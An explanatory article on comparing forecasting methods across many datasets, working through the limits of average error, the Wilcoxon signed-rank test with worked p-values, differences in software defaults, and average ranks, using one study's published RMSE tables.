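# Comparing forecasting methods across many datasets with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and average ranks

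## Why can average error fail to show which forecasting method is better?

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand, retail sales or a share price, from its past values. Methods range from repeating the last observed value to running large neural networks. Researchers compare them by running each one on the same datasets and measuring how far its forecasts are from the actual values. The best methods often have similar errors, so researchers use statistical tests to help judge whether a difference would probably appear again on new datasets or arose by chance from the choice of datasets.

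Two tests are commonly used to compare forecasting methods across many datasets. The signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, compares two methods, and the test Milton Friedman introduced in 1937 compares three or more. Both replace raw errors with ranks. Demšar (2006) recommended them to machine learning researchers in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, after surveying five years of papers from a leading conference. Depending on the year, only about a quarter to a half of the relevant papers had used any statistical procedure to compare methods overall. Demšar wrote about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. His reasoning starts from the weaknesses of average error and also applies to forecasting.

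### The error table

Comparing k methods on n datasets produces a table with n rows and k columns. Each cell holds the error of one method on one dataset.

A series is one sequence of observations, such as the daily sales of one product in one shop. A dataset is one forecasting problem and may hold one series or thousands. Each dataset contributes one row to the table. The horizon is the number of time steps ahead that a method must predict, counted from the forecast origin, which is the last observation available to the method. The same sales data pose different problems at horizons of 7 and 30 days, and some studies enter these problems as separate rows.

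To fill a cell, a researcher hides the end of each series, uses the method to forecast the hidden part and averages the errors. Many studies repeat this from several forecast origins, each with its own test window. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 datasets, uses up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series and a single window for those with more than 2,000. When a method crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark substitutes the error of a simple baseline. Each cell is already an average over time steps, and often over windows and series, before anyone averages down the column.

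### How the common measures distort

Write yₜ for the actual value at time t, ŷₜ for the forecast and eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ for the error. For one series and a horizon of h steps, with the sums running over those h steps unless marked otherwise, the four usual measures are:

- Mean absolute error, MAE = (1/h) Σ |eₜ|. It carries the units of the series, so series with large values outweigh series with small ones.
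- Root mean squared error, RMSE = √[(1/h) Σ eₜ²]. It also carries units, and the squaring gives a few large misses most of the weight.
- Mean absolute percentage error, MAPE = (100/h) Σ |eₜ / yₜ|. It has no units, but it becomes enormous when an actual value is close to zero and has no value at all when one is exactly zero.
- Mean absolute scaled error, MASE = MAE / a, where a = [1/(T − m)] Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|, summed over the past data from t = m + 1 to T. Here T is the number of past observations and m the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data. A series that happened to be steady in the past has a small a, which inflates its later errors.

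The quantity a is the average past error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, but their version scales by the error of the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. They had found that earlier measures failed on ordinary data, such as Disney's monthly stock returns, which include zeros and negative numbers, and the sales of a lubricant, which include zeros.

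The choice of error measure also favours some methods over others. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that squared errors reward forecasts of the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute errors reward forecasts of the median. A method trained to minimise absolute error therefore has an advantage when methods are compared on mean absolute error (MAE). If a product sells nothing on most days, its median daily sales are zero, so a constant forecast of zero can score best on MAE even though it is useless for ordering stock.

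### Eleven methods on eight datasets

*Some variation of COBRA in sequential learning setup* (Bhambu and Dey, 2024) compares eleven methods on eight datasets, and its results table shows how averaging can affect such a comparison. Three of the datasets are financial (Bitcoin, the Dow Jones index and the S&P 500) and run from January 2015 to June 2023. The other five contain half-hourly electricity data from Australian states for December 2022. The study used 10% of each dataset for testing. The table is small enough for a reader to check the arithmetic by hand, though it doesn't show which methods are best today.

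The dynamic proximity ensemble (DPE), one of two methods that Bhambu and Dey propose, combines several component models. It forecasts by averaging past outcomes from situations similar to the present one, and it treats two situations as similar if enough of the component models give nearly the same prediction for both. XGBoost, one of the established methods in the comparison, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The RMSE figures for DPE and XGBoost are as follows.

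| Dataset | DPE | XGBoost | XGBoost minus DPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.0125 | 0.0119 | −0.0006 |
| Dow Jones | 0.0087 | 0.0083 | −0.0004 |
| S&P 500 | 0.0060 | 0.0062 | +0.0002 |
| South Australia | 0.0078 | 0.0103 | +0.0025 |
| New South Wales | 0.0070 | 0.0503 | +0.0433 |
| Victoria | 0.0101 | 0.0102 | +0.0001 |
| Tasmania | 0.0076 | 0.0140 | +0.0064 |
| Queensland | 0.0030 | 0.0669 | +0.0639 |
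| Mean of all eight | 0.0078 | 0.0223 | +0.0144 |
| Mean without New South Wales and Queensland | 0.0088 | 0.0102 | +0.0014 |

XGBoost's overall mean error is almost three times DPE's, but DPE does not forecast far better on a typical dataset. XGBoost has the lower error on Bitcoin and the Dow Jones, and the two methods are nearly equal on the S&P 500 and Victoria. New South Wales and Queensland account for about 93% of the total gap. Without them, DPE's mean error is only about 13% lower than XGBoost's.

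A method can also have a lower mean error than another while doing worse on most datasets. The study includes a Transformer, a type of neural network, whose mean RMSE is 0.0098, less than half of XGBoost's. Yet XGBoost has the lower error on five of the eight datasets. Its mean is higher because of very large errors on two datasets. Demšar notes that a total failure on one problem can outweigh fair results on most others, and that an excellent result on one can hide poor results elsewhere.

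A few series can dominate the average error even when a comparison includes many. The M-Competition of 1982 tested forecasting methods on 1,001 series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports a later re-examination by Chatfield, who found that five of those series dominated the rankings by RMSE. The other 996 had little influence on which method ranked best.

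The datasets that dominate an average can also change with the error measure. Bhambu and Dey also report MAPE for the same methods and datasets. Mean MAPE is 0.0379 for DPE and 0.0537 for XGBoost, so XGBoost's mean error is 1.4 times DPE's, compared with 2.8 times under RMSE, and most of the remaining gap comes from Tasmania. In Queensland, where XGBoost's RMSE is 22 times that of DPE, its MAPE is only a quarter higher (0.0020 against 0.0016). A few very large misses could explain this difference between the measures, but so could a misprint, and the published tables are not enough to tell which. At least one other cell looks like a misprint, because the RMSE table gives 0.0010 for LSTM, a neural network, in Victoria but marks another method's 0.0089 as the best result in that row. When an average depends mostly on one or two extreme cells, any mistake in those cells carries over into the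 average.

### Whether the errors can be added at all

The average of raw errors can favor a different method when only the units change, because an error of a given size does not mean the same thing on every dataset. Suppose method A has an MAE of 50 megawatts on an electricity dataset and 30 points on a share index, while method B has 60 megawatts and 24 points. The means are 40 for A and 42 for B, so A appears better. If the researcher records the electricity data in gigawatts instead, the means become about 15 and 12, and B appears better, even though the forecasts are the same.

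Scaling removes this particular problem. Bhambu and Dey rescaled their data so that the lowest value in the training data became 0 and the highest became 1, which makes an RMSE of 0.01 equal to one hundredth of the range. But they had first replaced each series with its running total, so the range is that of accumulated prices or accumulated demand, and it is hard to say why a hundredth of one should matter as much as a hundredth of the other. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find a scaling that works for every kind of irregular series. For instance, measures that divide by past values or past errors mislead when the level of a series suddenly shifts.

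Datasets also differ in how accurately they can be forecast. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus pure noise, so no method can systematically beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation. Matching the naive forecast is therefore the best a method can reliably do on a random walk, but it would indicate a poor method on a series with a strong weekly pattern. Demšar cites the machine learning researcher Geoffrey Webb: "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". Demšar argues that if they are not, their average is meaningless.

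Many recent benchmarks average error ratios instead. Shchur and colleagues divide each method's error by that of a fixed baseline on the same task, then take the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the R-th root of the product of R ratios. A ratio of 2 on one task therefore cancels a ratio of ½ on another. Their skill score is 1 minus this mean, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, uses the same score. Demšar had been sceptical of such ratios because taking their geometric mean amounts to averaging their logarithms.

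The geometric mean of DPE's error divided by XGBoost's is 0.48, whereas the ratio of the two ordinary means is 0.35, so the extreme rows have less influence on the geometric mean. They still have much of their influence, though, since dropping New South Wales and Queensland raises the geometric mean to 0.87. Using ratios helps by making the rows more comparable, but two of the eight datasets still determine whether DPE's advantage looks large or modest.

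### What could have happened by chance

Even when errors are perfectly comparable and no row is extreme, a mean doesn't show how easily it could have come out differently. If the researchers had chosen eight other datasets, the means would have changed. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that error measures in general rank the methods in a study but don't show whether the best one won by luck on that sample.

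The size of that change can be estimated from the spread of the differences in the table. XGBoost's mean error exceeds DPE's by 0.0144. The standard error of this gap, roughly the amount it would typically vary from one set of eight datasets to another, is 0.0088. The gap is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence for a threefold difference. Most of the gap, and most of the uncertainty about it, comes from the same two rows.

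A statistical test makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It starts with a null hypothesis, here that the two methods do not differ systematically, and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

Counting wins is the simplest example. DPE had lower error than XGBoost on six of the eight datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, and the datasets were independent, the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be 74/256, or about 0.29. Such a split would not be unusual for two equally good methods. The signed-rank test uses more information from the same results because it also ranks the differences in error by size.

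A test can produce a false positive, which means finding a difference between the methods when there is none, or a false negative, which means missing a real difference. Researchers usually declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits false positives to about one in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. This threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. With eight datasets, a count of wins reaches the threshold only if one method wins all eight, since a seven-to-one split has a p-value of 0.07. A method that truly has the lower error on 80% of datasets would win all eight only about 17% of the time, so this test would usually miss the difference.

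*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure how large or important a difference is. A high p-value is also not evidence that two methods are equally good. The 0.29 above is compatible with no difference between DPE and XGBoost, but also with a substantial difference that eight datasets are too few to detect.

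Demšar states that the sample size in these calculations is the number of datasets, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. The question is whether one method tends to do better across forecasting problems, so each problem supplies one observation. Each Australian state in the study contributes 1,488 half-hourly readings for the month. Treating the errors at all these points as separate observations could give a very small p-value, but it would only test whether DPE forecasts better than XGBoost for that state in that month. A longer test period makes each error in the table more reliable but does not increase the sample size.

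### When the average is the right summary

Averages are still suitable when the errors share a unit that matters to someone, most clearly money. Suppose a company buys electricity for all five Australian states and pays the same penalty for every megawatt by which its forecast misses. Its total penalty is then proportional to the sum of the absolute errors in megawatts, so the method with the lowest average MAE costs the least. If a method fails badly in New South Wales and Queensland, the company pays for that failure, and a summary that played it down would be misleading. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise accept scale-dependent measures when the largest series are the ones the business cares about. Demšar makes a similar exception for closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals.

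An average error represents a cost only if the errors are measured in the real unit of cost. Average RMSE on rescaled data is not a cost, even if the original data were prices or megawatts. A cost average also describes only the datasets included in it. A company that operates in five regions and is about to enter a sixth would still want to know how much the average depends on those five.

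## How does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compare two methods?

The signed-rank test is a compromise between comparing averages and counting wins. It ranks the margins between the two methods by size, so a wide win counts for more than a narrow one, but only according to rank. A margin a hundred times wider than the next one down still ranks only one place higher.

### The calculation

To compare methods A and B on n datasets, a researcher takes four steps:

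1. Subtract A's error from B's on each dataset. A positive difference means that A had the lower error.
2. Rank the differences by absolute size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get R+, and those of the negative differences to get R−. Together they always come to n(n + 1)/2.
4. Take the smaller of the two sums as the test statistic, T.

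If T is small, nearly all the large differences favour the same method. Here are the ranks for the RMSE of DPE and XGBoost, sorted by the size of the difference.

| Dataset | XGBoost minus DPE | Rank | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | +0.0001 | 1 | DPE |
| S&P 500 | +0.0002 | 2 | DPE |
| Dow Jones | −0.0004 | 3 | XGBoost |
| Bitcoin | −0.0006 | 4 | XGBoost |
| South Australia | +0.0025 | 5 | DPE |
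| Tasmania | +0.0064 | 6 | DPE |
| New South Wales | +0.0433 | 7 | DPE |
| Queensland | +0.0639 | 8 | DPE |

XGBoost's two wins have ranks 3 and 4, so R− = 7. The ranks of DPE's six wins sum to R+ = 29. T is the smaller of the two sums, so T = 7. The difference in Queensland is 639 times the one in Victoria, but its rank is only eight times as large.

### The null distribution

If the two methods do not differ systematically, a difference of any given size is equally likely to favour either one. With the eight ranks held fixed, each sign is then like the toss of a fair coin, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns in which the positive and negative rank sums are at least as unequal as those observed.

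For T = 7, this means counting the sets of ranks between 1 and 8 that add up to 7 or less.

| Sum | Sets of ranks with that sum | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3; 1+2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4; 1+3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5; 1+4; 2+3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6; 1+5; 2+4; 1+2+3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7; 1+6; 2+5; 3+4; 1+2+4 | 5 |

There are 19 such sets. A two-sided test also counts the 19 cases in which DPE has the small sum instead of XGBoost, so the p-value is 2 × 19/256 = 38/256, or 0.148. That is about half the 0.29 from counting wins, because XGBoost's two wins were both narrow.

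For larger n, a computer does the same count by bringing in one rank at a time. If c(n, s) is the number of sets of the ranks 1 to n that add up to s, then c(n, s) = c(n − 1, s) + c(n − 1, s − n). The first term counts the sets without rank n, and the second counts the sets with it.

When n is large, a normal distribution is a good approximation. McGill University's *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)*, a set of lecture slides, writes the positive sum as R+ = Σ rᵢzᵢ, where rᵢ is the rank of dataset i and zᵢ is 1 for a positive difference and 0 for a negative one. Under the null hypothesis each zᵢ is 1 with probability one half, so each term has mean rᵢ/2 and variance rᵢ²/4. Adding these over the ranks 1 to n gives

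mean = n(n + 1)/4 and variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

For n = 8 the mean is 18 and the variance is 51, so the standard deviation is 7.14. The observed sum of 7 gives z = (7 − 18)/7.14 = −1.54 and a p-value of about 0.12. A continuity correction, which moves T half a unit towards the mean because rank sums come in whole steps, raises the p-value to 0.14. With so few datasets the exact p-value is easy to compute, so there is no reason to prefer the approximation.

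Bhambu and Dey report a p-value of 0.1 for this pair. Their p-values are consistent with exact values truncated to one significant digit. For DPE against the Transformer, they report 0.007. DPE has the lower error on all eight datasets in that comparison, so T = 0 and the exact p-value is 2/256 = 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight datasets. The Transformer's mean error exceeds DPE's by only 0.0020, compared with 0.0144 for XGBoost, but the Transformer comparison has the smaller p-value because its differences all favor DPE.

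Before computers, researchers looked up the largest significant T in a printed table, and many textbooks still teach this method. With eight datasets, T must be 3 or less for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Readers can easily use the wrong row of the table. *Comparing algorithms on N datasets*, lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, works through another example with n = 8 and T = 7. It compares T with 8, the two-sided critical value for ten datasets, and rejects the null hypothesis, although the exact p-value is again 0.148.

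### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only the patterns that favour one chosen method. For the alternative that DPE is better, the 19 patterns give a p-value of 19/256 = 0.074, half the two-sided value. Using this smaller p-value is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results and would treat a clear win for XGBoost as no finding. A researcher who picks the direction after seeing which method did better, and still uses the 0.05 threshold, doubles the false positive rate to about one in ten. The two-sided test is the safer default because people comparing their own new method with an older one rarely want to ignore the possibility that theirs is worse.

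### Ties and zero differences

Differences of the same absolute size tie, and each gets the average of the ranks they occupy together. In the MAPE figures for DPE and XGBoost, for example, XGBoost wins by 0.0004 on the Dow Jones and DPE wins by 0.0004 in Queensland, so the two datasets share ranks 2 and 3 and get 2.5 each. XGBoost also wins on Bitcoin (rank 4) and in Victoria (rank 6), so T = 2.5 + 4 + 6 = 12.5. Going through all 256 sign patterns with these ranks gives a p-value of 122/256, or 0.48. In the normal approximation, the variance is still a quarter of the sum of the squared ranks, and the tie lowers this variance from 51 to 50.875.

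A difference of exactly zero is harder to handle because it has no sign. Zeros appear when two methods produce the same forecast. They also appear in benchmarks that substitute a baseline's error for a failed run, if both methods fail on the same task. There are three common ways to deal with them:

- Wilcoxon's own approach drops the zeros and ranks the remaining differences, which reduces n.
- John Pratt's method, from 1959, ranks all the differences including the zeros, then leaves the zeros' ranks out of both sums.
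- Demšar ranks all the differences and splits the zeros' ranks evenly between R+ and R−, ignoring one zero if their number is odd.

Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses a fixed setting and the other tunes it. Two differences are zero, and the tuned version wins ten of the other twelve. All three ways of handling the zeros lead to the same conclusion. Dropping them gives T = 6.5 and a p-value of 0.0073, and Pratt's method gives T = 10.5 and a p-value of 0.0078. The even split gives T = 12, for which the standard distribution for 14 datasets gives a p-value of 0.0085.

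The ways of handling zero differences can disagree sharply when most differences are zero. Suppose two methods have identical errors on 94 of 100 datasets, and A wins the other six. Dropping the zeros and an exact calculation with Pratt's method both give a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, because only six signs can vary. Splitting the zeros evenly gives about 0.31 by the normal approximation. The first two results are evidence that A tends to win where the methods differ, while the even split treats the 94 ties as evidence that the methods are equal. The appropriate choice depends on the claim, and a study with many zeros should state how many there were.

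*On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compares Wilcoxon's and Pratt's approaches to handling ties by how efficiently they use large samples, and finds that each is better in some situations.

### Why software gives different p-values

Programs differ in how they treat zeros, when they switch from the exact calculation to an approximation, and whether they apply the continuity correction. The table gives the defaults for the Python scientific library SciPy, the statistical language R (as described in R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*), and the commercial package JMP.

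| | SciPy | R Project | JMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero differences | Dropped | Pratt's method in recent versions | Pratt's method |
| Exact p-value without ties or zeros | Up to n = 50 | Below n = 50 | Up to n = 20 |
| Approximation for larger n | Normal, no continuity correction | Normal, with continuity correction | Student's t |

When there are ties or zeros, SciPy goes through every sign pattern if n is at most 13 and uses the normal approximation if n is larger.

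R has changed its defaults recently, so the same script can give different output on two computers running different versions of R. R Project (2025) added exact p-values for data with ties. Exact calculations keep zero differences in the ranking from version 4.6.0, and approximate ones do so from version 4.7.0. An automated test log for an R package, *check results fuzzyRankTests*, includes results from both approaches on the same data. The rank sum is 66.5 with a p-value of 0.034 in the older output, and 102 with a p-value of 0.037 in the newer output. The rank sum changed far more than the p-value because keeping the zeros raises the ranks of the other differences.

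Computer rounding can also break ties. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so two differences that are both 0.0004 on paper may differ in the sixteenth digit and receive separate ranks. In the MAPE example, that would change T from 12.5 to 12 or 13 and the p-value from 0.48 to 0.46 or 0.55. SciPy's documentation has a four-observation example in which this effect alone changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56, and it recommends rounding the differences before passing them to the test. In May 2026, R began comparing differences to seven significant digits by default (R Project, 2026).

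Commercial packages also differ. In PSI AIMS's *R vs SAS vs StatXact*, only R and StatXact gave matching signed-rank p-values. A study can avoid most of this confusion by reporting n, T, the number of zeros, the software version and whether the p-value is exact.

### The rank-sum test is a different test

When two methods forecast the same datasets, their errors come in pairs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses this pairing, unlike the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test and compares two unpaired samples, such as the recovery times of two separate groups of patients. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper, *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, reprinted as Wilcoxon (1992), begins by distinguishing unpaired replications from paired comparisons. Forecasting researchers sometimes confuse the two tests. For example, Hewamalage and colleagues name the "Wilcoxon rank-sum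 test", citing Mann and Whitney, as a test for comparing two forecasts.

The rank-sum test is wrong for these errors because it assumes that all 16 are independent, when they are eight pairs, each from one dataset. It compares every XGBoost error with every DPE error, even when they come from different datasets, such as Bitcoin and Tasmania. XGBoost's error is larger in 52 of these 64 comparisons, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.038. The signed-rank test gives 0.148, so only the rank-sum test finds a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

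More often, ignoring the pairing hides a real difference, because the variation between datasets is much larger than the variation between methods. The McGill slides show this with t-tests on measurements taken before and after a treatment. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.427, and the paired test gives one that rounds to 0.000. In R, the function wilcox.test performs both Wilcoxon tests. Given two columns of errors, it runs the rank-sum test unless the user asks for a paired test.

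### What the null hypothesis says

The exact calculation assumes that each difference, whatever its size, is equally likely to favour either method. The SciPy and R documentation therefore states the null hypothesis as the differences being distributed symmetrically about zero. Many courses, including Penn State's *Lesson 20*, present the test as a test for a median. This is correct only when the distribution is symmetric, in which case the median and mean are equal.

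If two methods are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would leave the probability of every result unchanged, the distribution of their differences is symmetric about zero. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that the methods are not interchangeable, but it is less clear how they differ. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), which criticises the test's use in research on search engines and other information retrieval systems, argues that the null hypothesis combines two claims, that the mean difference is zero and that the differences are symmetric. The test may therefore reject the null hypothesis only because the differences are asymmetric.

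Two constructed cases, each with 24 datasets, illustrate the problem. For n = 24, the test statistic's null distribution has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 35.

In the first case, A's error is about 1 unit lower than B's on 21 datasets and about 7 units higher on the other three, so the average difference is zero. A's three losses get ranks 22, 23 and 24, so T is 69 and the p-value is about 0.02. In the second case, each method wins on 12 datasets, but all of A's wins are by wider margins than its losses. The losses get ranks 1 to 12, so T is 78 and the p-value is about 0.04.

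Both results are significant in A's favour, but they would support different decisions. For a company that pays for every unit of error, choosing A would save money only in the second case.

The same rank sum is also a count, which explains both results. If we average the two differences for every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, R+ is the number of positive averages when there are no ties or zeros. For DPE and XGBoost, 29 of the 36 averages are positive. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) defines the statistic through such pairs. The test therefore detects whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more often positive than negative, which can differ from what the mean or the share of wins suggests. The median of these pair averages, called the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, measures the size of the difference.

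Benavoli and colleagues note that the test is miscalibrated when the distribution is not symmetric, so its false-positive rate may not be the stated 5%. Strict use would require testing for symmetry first. But failing to reject symmetry does not establish it, and the extra test would need its own correction, so researchers usually skip this step, as Benavoli and colleagues do. Collecting more datasets does not help, because any asymmetry then becomes easier to detect. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* contrasts this with the t-test, which becomes more reliable as the sample grows.

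Checking the differences directly makes a small p-value easier to interpret. If their mean, their median and the count of wins all favour the same method, it is fairly safe to conclude that this method is better. Forecasting papers often omit this check. *Sequence Complementor* (2025) tests its method against a baseline on all its datasets and concludes that a p-value far below 0.05 "confirms the statistical superiority" of the method. The test supports only the weaker claim that the differences are not symmetric about zero.

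### Choosing the scale of the differences

Taking logarithms of the errors never changes which method wins on a dataset, but it can change which wins count most in the test. In the constructed example below, A has the lower error on six datasets with large errors, and B has the lower error on one dataset with small errors.

| Dataset | Error of A | Error of B | B minus A | Rank of difference | B divided by A | Rank of log ratio |
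|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | +10 | 2 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 92 | +12 | 3 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 84 | +14 | 4 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | +15 | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 78 | +18 | 6 | 1.30 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 70 | +20 | 7 | 1.40 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 |

On the original scale, B's only win is the smallest difference, so T = 1 and the p-value is 4/128, or 0.03. On the log scale, that win is the largest difference because B halves A's error, so T = 7 and the p-value is 38/128, or 0.30. A researcher would declare a difference between the methods only on the original scale.

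With plain ratios, the size of the difference depends on which method is in the denominator. On dataset 7, B's error is 50% below A's, but A's is 100% above B's. The log ratio has the same size in both directions. Another option, which Demšar mentions, is to divide each difference by the average of the two errors. The size of this measure always increases with the size of the log ratio, so it gives the same ranks and the same signed-rank result.

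The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks differences across datasets, so recording one dataset in gigawatts instead of megawatts can change the result. As Demšar notes, the sizes of the differences affect the result only through their order, but that order has to be meaningful. Hewamalage and colleagues write that the errors need not be scale-free for the Wilcoxon test because it ranks the methods on each series separately. This is true of the sign test and other tests that rank methods within a dataset, but not of the signed-rank test.

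Raw differences make sense when all the errors are in the same unit and a unit of error matters equally everywhere. Log ratios are usually better when datasets differ in units or difficulty and the claim is about proportional improvement. Dividing both methods' errors on a dataset by the same number doesn't change their log ratio, so MAE and MASE give the same result when each dataset is a single series. But log ratios are undefined when an error is zero, and they give a change from 0.001 to 0.002 as much weight as one from 10 to 20.

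If the methods are interchangeable, the differences are symmetric on both scales, so either test is valid. Running both and reporting only the smaller p-value is invalid because it raises the probability of a false positive. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and can report the other as a check. The choice makes no difference for DPE and XGBoost, because XGBoost's two wins still have ranks 3 and 4 when log ratios are used.

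### The paired t-test and the sign test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error: t = d̄/(s/√n), where d̄ is the mean of the n differences and s is their standard deviation. The sign test counts wins. The table gives two-sided p-values for DPE against XGBoost from all three tests. The last column shows the first column of p-values recalculated with the Queensland difference made ten times larger.

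| Test | RMSE as published | Logarithm of RMSE | Queensland difference × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Signed-rank test | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Paired t-test | 0.145 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The t-test and the signed-rank test nearly agree on the published figures. The last column shows a weakness of the t-test, which gives weaker evidence for DPE when DPE's largest win is made ten times larger. This happens because the extreme value increases the standard error faster than it increases the mean.

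Demšar names two problems with the t-test besides outliers. It requires differences that are comparable in size across datasets, and with fewer than about 30 datasets it also requires them to follow a normal distribution. Tests of normality are least able to detect a violation in small samples, which is when the t-test relies on that assumption. If the assumptions hold, the t-test is more likely than the signed-rank test to detect a real difference.

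*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses the signed-rank test instead of the t-test because MASE values across its series are strongly right-skewed. It also distinguishes its test from the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares errors over time within one series. Skewed errors are a reason for caution with the t-test, but they don't by themselves justify the signed-rank test, because both tests use the differences between two methods' errors. If those differences are also skewed, they violate the signed-rank test's assumption of symmetry. If they are symmetric, the objection to the t-test is mainly about outliers.

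The sign test makes the weakest assumptions, requiring only that the datasets are independent, not that the sizes of the differences are comparable between them. It is the right test when the claim is only that one method wins more often than the other. Its drawback is that one method must win on almost every dataset to reach significance, as with the eight datasets here. Readers should use Demšar's table of required wins with care, because it is labelled as two-sided but its values fit a one-sided test. For eight datasets the table requires seven wins, but the two-sided p-value for seven out of eight is 0.07. In the C4.5 example, Demšar counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant at 0.05, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

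### Demšar's experiment with real datasets

In 2006, Demšar compared four tests on real results: the signed-rank test, the sign test, and the paired t-test on both absolute and relative differences. He ran seven classification methods on forty real-world datasets from a public repository. For each pair of methods, he simulated 1,000 studies, each using ten datasets drawn from the forty, and applied all four tests.

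He also varied how much the choice of datasets favoured one method. The chance of drawing dataset i was proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−k·dᵢ)), where dᵢ is the difference in accuracy between the two methods on that dataset. At k = 0, every dataset was equally likely to be drawn. Larger values of k simulated the bias of researchers who choose datasets suited to the method they want to promote.

In almost all cases, the signed-rank test gave lower p-values and rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-tests on absolute and relative differences. The t-test on relative differences was slightly weaker than the one on absolute differences, and the sign test was much weaker than the other three. Since the t-test should reject more often when its assumptions hold, Demšar concluded that real comparisons violate them. He recommended the signed-rank test unless there are many datasets or good reason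 to expect normally distributed differences.

The signed-rank test was the least replicable test when replicability, or how well repeated studies agree, was measured as the probability that two simulated studies reach the same verdict at the 0.05 threshold. It was the most replicable by a measure based on the variance of the p-values. The first measure favours weak tests. A test that rejects in half of the studies has a replicability of about 0.5, one that rejects in a tenth has 0.82, and one that never rejects has 1. The signed-rank test scored poorly on this measure because its p-values were often close to 0.05, where small changes in the choice of datasets reverse the verdict. For such borderline results, Demšar advised using as many suitable datasets as possible.

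The experiment measured how often the tests rejected the null hypothesis, but not how often their results were correct. Demšar deliberately used real data, so the correct answer was unknown, and he argued that it depends partly on which kind of difference the researcher cares about. Some of the signed-rank test's additional rejections could therefore reflect asymmetric differences instead of a greater ability to detect a better method. The simulated studies also overlapped, since two random draws of ten from the same forty datasets share 2.5 datasets on average, so they probably agreed more often than studies with entirely new datasets would. Finally, the results concern classifier accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, whereas forecast errors have no upper limit and can produce far more extreme differences.

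## What does an average rank measure, and what does it hide?

The signed-rank test compares two methods at a time. Most forecasting studies include more, and many summarise their results by each method's average rank (or mean rank). This is calculated by ranking the methods within each dataset, whereas the signed-rank test ranks the differences between two methods across datasets.

### The calculation

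On each dataset, the k methods get ranks from 1 for the lowest error to k for the highest. Methods with equal errors each get the average of the places they occupy. A method's rank is therefore 1, plus the number of methods with a lower error, plus half the number of other methods with the same error. Its average rank, R, is the mean of its ranks over all n datasets.

The table below shows the RMSE of four of the methods in Bhambu and Dey's study, with ranks among these four in brackets. Hybrid-LSTM is a neural network that combines two designs for sequential data.

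| Dataset | DPE | Hybrid-LSTM | XGBoost | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.0125 (2) | 0.0134 (4) | 0.0119 (1) | 0.0132 (3) |
| Dow Jones | 0.0087 (2) | 0.0093 (4) | 0.0083 (1) | 0.0092 (3) |
| S&P 500 | 0.0060 (1) | 0.0073 (4) | 0.0062 (2) | 0.0071 (3) |
| South Australia | 0.0078 (1.5) | 0.0078 (1.5) | 0.0103 (3) | 0.0110 (4) |
| New South Wales | 0.0070 (1) | 0.0078 (2) | 0.0503 (4) | 0.0098 (3) |
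| Victoria | 0.0101 (2) | 0.0092 (1) | 0.0102 (3) | 0.0137 (4) |
| Tasmania | 0.0076 (1) | 0.0082 (2) | 0.0140 (4) | 0.0103 (3) |
| Queensland | 0.0030 (1) | 0.0035 (2) | 0.0669 (4) | 0.0040 (3) |
| Average rank | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Mean error | 0.0078 | 0.0083 | 0.0223 | 0.0098 |

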